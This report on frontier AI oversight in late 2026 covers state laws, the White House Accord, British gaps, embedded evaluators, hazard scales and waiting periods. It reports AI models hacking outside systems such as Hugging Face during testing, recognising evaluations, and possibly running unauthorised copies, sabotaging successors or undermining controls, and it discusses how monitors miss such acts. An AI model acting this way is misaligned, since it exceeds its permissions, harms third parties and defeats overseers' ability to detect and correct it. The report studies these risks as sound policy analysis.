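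The public can see very little of what the law has achieved. Incident reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that state legislators and the governor would receive the incident reports instead, possibly with redactions. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until January 2027. The public learned of the incidents that alarmed politicians in 2026 because companies or victims announced them.

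Confidentiality can make companies more willing to report, as it does with pilots. But NASA also turns pilots' reports into warnings for other airlines. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The list of recipients doesn't include other developers, who might have the same weakness in their test environments.

The "trust but verify" approach is weaker on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough". METR could compare Anthropic's public account of its acceleration in August with the private version only because Anthropic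 let it read both. SB 53 does not give California officials the right to ask for the private version.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers by forbidding developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally and give whoever made the report monthly updates on the company's response.

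SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, though a general whistleblower law protects others who report violations. The SB 53 protection also covers only reports to certain people, such as the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and not reports to outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, could not rely on it for those conversations alone, even if his account is correct.

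### When the company writes the rule

A developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. Brookings describes this as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate promises into commitments the state can enforce. A company that promised in 2024 to test every model could quietly skip a test, but now it would risk a fine. The law should matter most for developers that had published little. California's legislature observed that the major companies had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough.

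However, SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer commits to at least two weeks of outside testing before each release, and another commits to "appropriate" testing. If both allow three days, only the first has clearly broken its framework. Likewise, it would be very hard to prove that Anthropic had broken its promise to "strongly consider" a pause. The company gave up its firmer commitment in February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect. It blamed competition, not the law, but the law allowed the change as long as the company published it with a justification.

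The fines are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. If the state discovers and proves one violation in five, a maximum fine of $1 million deters only violations that save the company less than $200,000. Delaying a release by one day to finish a promised test could easily cost more than that. Under the AI Act, the same developer could be fined up to $600 million. Bad publicity and investor lawsuits may worry a company more than the state's fine, but both depend on someone discovering the violation.

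Illinois tries to solve this with audits. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the result. Under the earlier text of the bill, the developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, though it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any important failures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and officials also receive the redacted copy.

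Auditors should make it harder to skip a promised test. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that they check each company against its own standards. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI followed every step of its procedure for Astra without deciding whether the safeguards were good enough. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence. Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the lobbying against the Illinois law, according to the NYU centre.

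A state could keep the advantages of this approach and still set a minimum. For example, it could require every framework to state how long outside testers get and what results would stop a release, but let the developer choose the figures. Vague promises would then break the law. A developer could still choose weak figures, but it would have to publish them, and readers could compare them with other developers' figures.

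### Can Congress override the states?

A federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. AI companies and their supporters argue for preemption on the grounds that they can't follow a different set of rules in every state. By July 2026 the states had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150 of them, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The argument for preemption is much weaker for the three frontier laws, which are so similar that OpenAI could design a single document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to match all of them.

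Congress has so far been unable to agree on whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ban on enforcing them. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* discusses press reports from 2026 that the White House was considering a bargain in which technology companies would support several online safety bills in return for some preemption. The institute, which favours free markets, urged the companies to refuse because it considered the safety bills unconstitutional.

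When Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). A federal law that only removes state rules became less likely after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. They take control in January 2027, but Trump can still veto what they pass. A compromise would probably have to combine preemption of state rules with some federal duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus around published safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state laws, so a duty to publish them may be the easiest to agree on.

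Such a compromise could make the rules stronger or weaker, depending on whether states can add stricter requirements to the federal ones. A federal law that copied SB 53 and barred stricter state rules would cancel Illinois's audits before the first one took place. California and Illinois have both prepared for a federal system. California may let developers satisfy its incident-reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones. The earlier Illinois text would accept a federal substitute for the whole law, but only if the substitute also required independent audits.

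### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name comes from a term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" the same day. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes chips for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the accord expects from companies developing frontier models:

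1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are dealt with.

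Unlike SB 53, the accord covers any unintended access to another computer system, even if nobody is hurt, so it clearly applies to what happened at Hugging Face. But it sets no deadlines, creates no legal duties and gives no regulator the power to check compliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

The best argument for the accord is its speed. The companies signed it ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, whereas Illinois's audit duty begins 15 months after the accord. A joint promise may also reassure a company that fears losing ground to a less careful competitor, at least if that competitor has signed. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows for the measures to become law later. If they had all hired auditors by the end of 2026, the accord would have produced results within three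 months, much faster than most legislation does.

The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu also notes that the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second layer requires an internal team to check the controls, but that team is of little use if executives can ignore its findings. The fourth layer might help, since the team would also report to the board. But the public cannot see whether that happens, because no layer requires a company to publish the results.

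### What Britain's institute can and cannot do

Britain has no law specifically for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models, does research and advises the government. Companies voluntarily give AISI access to unreleased models. It can publish what it finds, as it did with Claude Mythos 5 in August 2026, but it can't demand access to a model, require a company to report an incident or delay a release.

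A 2024 parliamentary inquiry raised concerns about reports that AISI had been unable to test some models before release, although companies had agreed to such testing at a summit at Bletchley Park the year before (Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*). In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a separate regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)).

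Ministers have generally answered that Britain should regulate AI where people use it. A hospital regulator would deal with AI in hospitals, for example, and a financial regulator with AI in banks. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that a minister gave this answer in July 2025 when asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. According to Westminster Brief, another minister repeated it in May 2026 and added that new legislation would let the government bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. This approach makes sense for a tool that recommends the wrong dose of a drug, but it doesn't help with a model that breaks into another company during a test, because nobody is using the model in a hospital or a bank yet.

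The Hugging Face incident increased the pressure on the British government. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what reporting requirements existed. Ten days later, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused" and complained that no single body coordinates AI regulation. It also objected that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses often know less about the risks.

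A third committee began hearings in October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of four leading developers, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's report appeared on 18 November, five weeks after the first hearing.

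### Ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The American state laws would fill only some of them.

| Gap in Britain | Closest rule in the American state laws |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm and risk | A definition of catastrophic risk, but no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be |
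| No legal power to get access to models | None for officials |
| No independent checks of safety claims | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Too little control over training, containment and internal use | Frameworks must cover internal use; confidential summaries go to the state |
| No duty to provide evidence of safety before release | Developers publish a summary of their own assessments by the day of release |
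| No duty to report incidents | Reports within 15 days or 72 hours |
| No power to restrict or stop a release | None |
| Weak safeguards for releases that can't be undone | None specific to published weights |
| Weak liability and redress for victims | Fines, which go to the state |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protection for some safety staff in California and Illinois |

If Britain copied all three state laws, it would get incident reports, published frameworks and some protection for whistleblowers, but officials still could not test a model against its developer's wishes or keep it off the market. The committee is particularly concerned about disagreements between AISI and a company over whether a model is safe. The company currently decides, but the committee thinks such decisions must ultimately rest with a government that answers to Parliament.

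It suggests that Britain may need five measures together rather than relying on one law: rules against known dangers, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm differs most from the American approach. A developer could follow its own framework and still breach this duty if a court or regulator decided that it should have done more. British employers and chemical plants have worked under a duty of this kind for decades. A court can decide which precautions are reasonable for a chemical plant by comparing it with other plants, but nobody has settled what a careful frontier developer does. Published frameworks would help settle this, which is a good reason to require them even if they are not enough.

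New powers could also reduce the cooperation AISI depends on, because companies may be more open with researchers who can't punish them. The committee calls AISI's work "invaluable" and wants to protect it. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes a separate regulator, which would let AISI keep its present role, although companies would be less open if they expected AISI to pass everything on to the regulator.

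British law also has limited reach, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would struggle to control a training run in California or to recall weights that a Chinese company had published. The committee therefore wants the government to use its 2027 G20 presidency to work towards an international convention, and has asked for evidence on how to do this. The government normally has two months to reply to a committee's report, so its answer on the ten gaps is due by 18 January 2027.

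## Outside inspectors, hazard levels and waiting periods

British officials can't demand access to an AI model, but resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work inside nuclear power plants every day. Each site normally has at least two. They can walk into the control room unannounced, read the plant's records and watch maintenance crews at work. The Commission has traditionally moved them to another plant after seven years at most so that they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect. Federal examiners also work on the premises of the largest American banks.

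Inspectors on site can still miss a danger or fail to stop it. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin lining held back the pressure. The plant had resident inspectors during the years the damage was growing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff had considered ordering a shutdown by the end of 2001 to have the lid examined, but let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that the staff had made that decision largely to protect the owner's finances.

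A similar problem arose in banking. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 110 federal examiners and other staff worked at JPMorgan Chase, but none were posted in the unit whose trades had just lost the bank billions of dollars.

### What tests of a finished model miss

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its systems and staff. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, the version of a model that the company is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late, because a model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release. For example, it might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor.

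Testers who see only the model also can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it, or what staff do when an alarm goes off. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff investigated an alarm and decided that nothing needed to stop. No test of a finished model could have uncovered that decision. An embedded evaluator could have questioned it, but might also have thought the alarm unimportant.

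Apollo is still concerned that models recognise when they are being tested. Embedded evaluators can compare checkpoints from different stages of training to see when a model's behaviour changed. They can also read the reasoning the model wrote down during ordinary work. This gives them evidence that doesn't come from a test, but it doesn't solve the problem, because a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

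Preparing for an outside review can also help a company find problems. During its own search, Anthropic missed one of the break-ins by its models, and found it only while gathering material for METR.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. He wanted the evaluators to report incidents, help assess how the company trains models, and check that it keeps its safety promises. On 12 September Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

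Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have desks, company equipment and internal software, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish. Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that it can't publish safety information that would help criminals or competitors, but outsiders can read it and report their conclusions.

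Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face and several other organisations.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI was the first to publish what it wanted from safety assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the four areas and seven principles that the company published on 22 September, including time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers often give software companies this time, which makes sense when attackers could exploit a flaw. There is less reason to wait when an assessor finds that a company ignored a warning.

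OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
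| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the quality of its monitoring | METR sets priorities within the chosen run; second assessment agreed only provisionally |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |

If Apollo's six people all work full time, they will spend nearly four times as much staff time at OpenAI as METR spent studying acceleration at Anthropic.

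Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the conditions. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read their unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many records of earlier training and test runs, and safety case documents. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

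The public will receive less, because OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is serious because Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators is that some of the worst risks arise before release. If Transluce finds that an internal-only model deceives its users, the board's committee will know, but people outside the company may not.

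Apollo has somewhat different terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from people who may be criticising it.

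In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. But he argues that the pilot falls well short of what Altman promised, and Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks for outside assessment. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

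NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation. An employee who fears the company's reaction would probably not make contact. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

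A pilot is a reasonable start, since OpenAI has to let outsiders into systems that thieves and foreign governments would like to reach. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. By then it should have published which of its requests OpenAI refused, so readers can judge whether the limits were really about security.

### How independent are the evaluators?

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's senior risk staff, apart from customers' private data. They also want companies to embed several evaluator organisations, let them speak freely to the board and protect them from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. Under their proposal, companies would have limited time to redact findings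 and could do so only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Anthropic's agreement with METR for the acceleration study allowed broader redaction, because the company could remove any non-public information.

The letter also says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. Accenture probably doesn't meet this condition at Anthropic, because in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Goodfire's position is awkward too. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's part of the pilot looks much like contract work. OpenAI's rules cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but an assessor whose findings go mainly to the company's own researchers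 is closer to a consultant than an inspector.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for accountants, and adds that it has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

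METR's work since then partly answers the objection about its independence. In November it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research, a criticism that a captive evaluator would be unlikely to publish. The objection about authority is stronger. Anthropic can end METR's access, which a bank can't do to its federal examiners, and METR can't order Anthropic to do anything.

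### When findings have no consequences

Even an inspector with legal powers may fail to get a problem fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank correct them.

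Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in a company may achieve little if their findings have no influence on its decisions. Its solution starts with the developer making specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or disprove. One of the four claims at OpenAI is that models have not tried to undermine their developer's controls during internal use. If Apollo disproves this claim, OpenAI will find the result harder to dismiss than a general concern.

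The claim also helps clarify what evidence Apollo needs. Suppose its staff choose 3,000 internal sessions at random and find no attempt at sabotage. By the rule of three, there could still be as many as one attempt in every 1,000 sessions. If OpenAI chose the sessions, Apollo could not draw even that conclusion. Apollo will receive records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, which is useful, but it also needs sessions that raised no alarm to estimate what the monitors missed.

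According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Inspectors with access to several million records still need to know which ones to read.

Some evidence suggests that findings can influence a company, but their effect is hard to separate from other causes. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. It had already told investors that this might happen soon, so METR may have affected only the timing, or nothing. A company could make its response easier to judge by publishing, for each serious finding, what it changed, who decided and by when.

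### Grading models like laboratories

Evaluators can check whether a company follows its own rules, but someone still has to decide whether those rules are strict enough. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving that job to the US government. It calls for an official scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards at each level, and federal examiners inside the leading companies to enforce those safeguards.

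The scale would be modeled on two older ones. American laboratories follow four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, which staff handle inside sealed cabinets or while wearing full-body suits with their own air supply. The Department of Energy grades its nuclear facilities by how far the effects of an accident could spread, from the immediate area to beyond the site. In both systems, a worse hazard requires more protection, regardless of who runs the site.

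Under the proposal, the standards agency NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with a plan for putting them into practice. Examiners would have full access to facilities and models during development. They would deal only with national security, not with business decisions or what a chatbot may say. According to the proposal, the Pentagon already stations its own staff in weapons factories.

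OpenAI and Anthropic use different thresholds for automated research, so the same speed-up could count as critical at one company and not at the other. A common scale would remove this inconsistency. Anthropic's original 2023 policy already had "AI Safety Levels" loosely based on biosafety levels, but the company wrote them itself and could change them.

A hazard level is harder to assign to an AI model than to a laboratory. Laboratory staff usually know which viruses they store, and operators of a nuclear site can weigh their plutonium. An AI developer learns what a model can do only by testing it, and the results may change with the software around the model, as they did when METR tested o1. A developer would also have a reason to test less thoroughly, because a lower hazard level would cost it less.

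Regulators could reduce this problem by treating a new model as one level more dangerous than its predecessor until tests showed otherwise. The examiners could then run the tests themselves. Starting at the higher level would slow developers' work on models that turned out to be harmless, but it would put safeguards in place during training, when nobody yet knows the right level.

### Permission to continue

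An aviation authority can go further than an inspector because it can refuse to certify an aircraft. Anthropic has moved towards a similar idea for AI. It had supported the state transparency laws, but in June 2026 its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that transparency alone was no longer enough. In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal law requiring risk assessments, embedded evaluators and testing by the government or organisations it licenses. Under this law, the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

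He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that complied could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points.

An AI agency would have no numerical limit like the FAA's for catastrophic failures, and no reliable way to measure a model against one. Amodei wants a clear procedure so that officials don't make arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science is so weak. He still supports the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

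### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

A waiting period avoids some of these judgements because officials can impose it without first deciding whether a model is safe. Amodei proposes that a model with significantly greater capabilities should not help improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. An agency could make the period much longer. The aim is to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people taking part or understanding the result.

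AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data or makes chips work more efficiently, and Amodei doesn't consider this dangerous in itself. But a model that secretly worked against its developer could do the most damage by influencing its successor. During the waiting period, staff could study how the model behaved in other work and perhaps detect the problem before then. Embedded evaluators could check computer records to confirm that nobody had broken the rule.

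Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment: for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. It can use the model for safety research immediately.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much such waits would delay two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. The second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

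| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they rest on generous assumptions. The forecasters assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, and that the shorter wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier, and it does nothing to slow other companies.

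A 60-day wait doesn't delay the next model by 60 days, because researchers carry on with the old one. Suppose a new model would make research r times as fast as the old model does, and the company has to wait w days before using it. The time lost is

w × (1 − 1/r)

If the new model makes research 25% faster, r is 1.25, and a 60-day wait sets the company back 12 days, while a 14-day wait sets it back just under three. Over five such models, the company would lose two months with the longer wait and two weeks with the shorter one. This sketch is much simpler than the forecasters' model, but it gives similar delays for the first milestone. It may also explain why the second milestone is delayed more. If a later model would triple the speed of research, a 60-day wait would set the company back 40 days.

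A company could weaken the rule by improving its models in small steps. Ten successive improvements of 5% compound to about 63%, though each might be too small to count as significantly greater capability. The rule would also have to define when the waiting period starts. If it starts when training ends, a company could use an unfinished version for research before then, unless the rule covered that too.

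Lawmakers could require the company to offer the model to the public during the waiting period. Outsiders would then see what it can do before it helps develop its successor, and the company could not keep its strongest models to itself for long. But the requirement could force the company to release a model before its safeguards were ready. OpenAI, for example, needed about four weeks to strengthen Astra's safeguards. Competitors could also use a public model for their own research, so the rule would have to apply to them too.

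### Six weeks' delay and two or three days

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

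The estimate is so small because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff can spend the six weeks finding better training methods to use in the postponed run, which should then produce a better model than it would have in November. Delaying one training run therefore slows progress much less than delaying all research would.

The figure measures only how much later dangerous abilities would arrive, not how much safer the training run becomes. If Anthropic uses those six weeks to close a security hole that could have let somebody steal the model, the delay is worthwhile even if the next generation arrives no later. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it closed such a hole.

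### How much time is enough?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the 14-day wait almost absurdly short. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the details, he thinks slowing to 85 would have been a better comparison. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that rapid self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits would delay that point by at most 84 days.

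Lifland is less critical of the 14-day wait. He thinks it has some value and gives the company practice, but he would make it much longer. He also prefers direct limits on the computing power companies may use for AI research, which would slow them even if they kept using older models.

Their larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety research needs. In September, Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

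The proposed initial wait of 60 to 90 days looks too short to give researchers the time Amodei says they need. Under the forecasters' generous assumptions, it would delay the later milestone by at most five months, less than half the shortest extension he hoped for. An agency could lengthen the wait, and he also proposes other measures.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

A company that sets its own waiting period can shorten it, especially if a competitor moves ahead. Amodei recognises this and wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, but in September he warned that some forms of cooperation would be legally difficult without government support.

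The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. American antitrust law forbids such agreements when they unreasonably restrain competition, and customers could suffer if companies jointly held back better products.

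Similar public statements don't prove an agreement, since each company could have its own reasons to fear moving too fast. A court would normally want evidence that the companies had coordinated. Anthropic's 14-day wait is also easier to defend than a joint one because the company adopted it alone. But the lawsuit could make lawyers more cautious about the detailed discussions that a shared limit would require.

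Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can generally lobby together for a law without breaking antitrust rules. If Congress made the waiting period compulsory, companies would not need to agree with one another to observe it.
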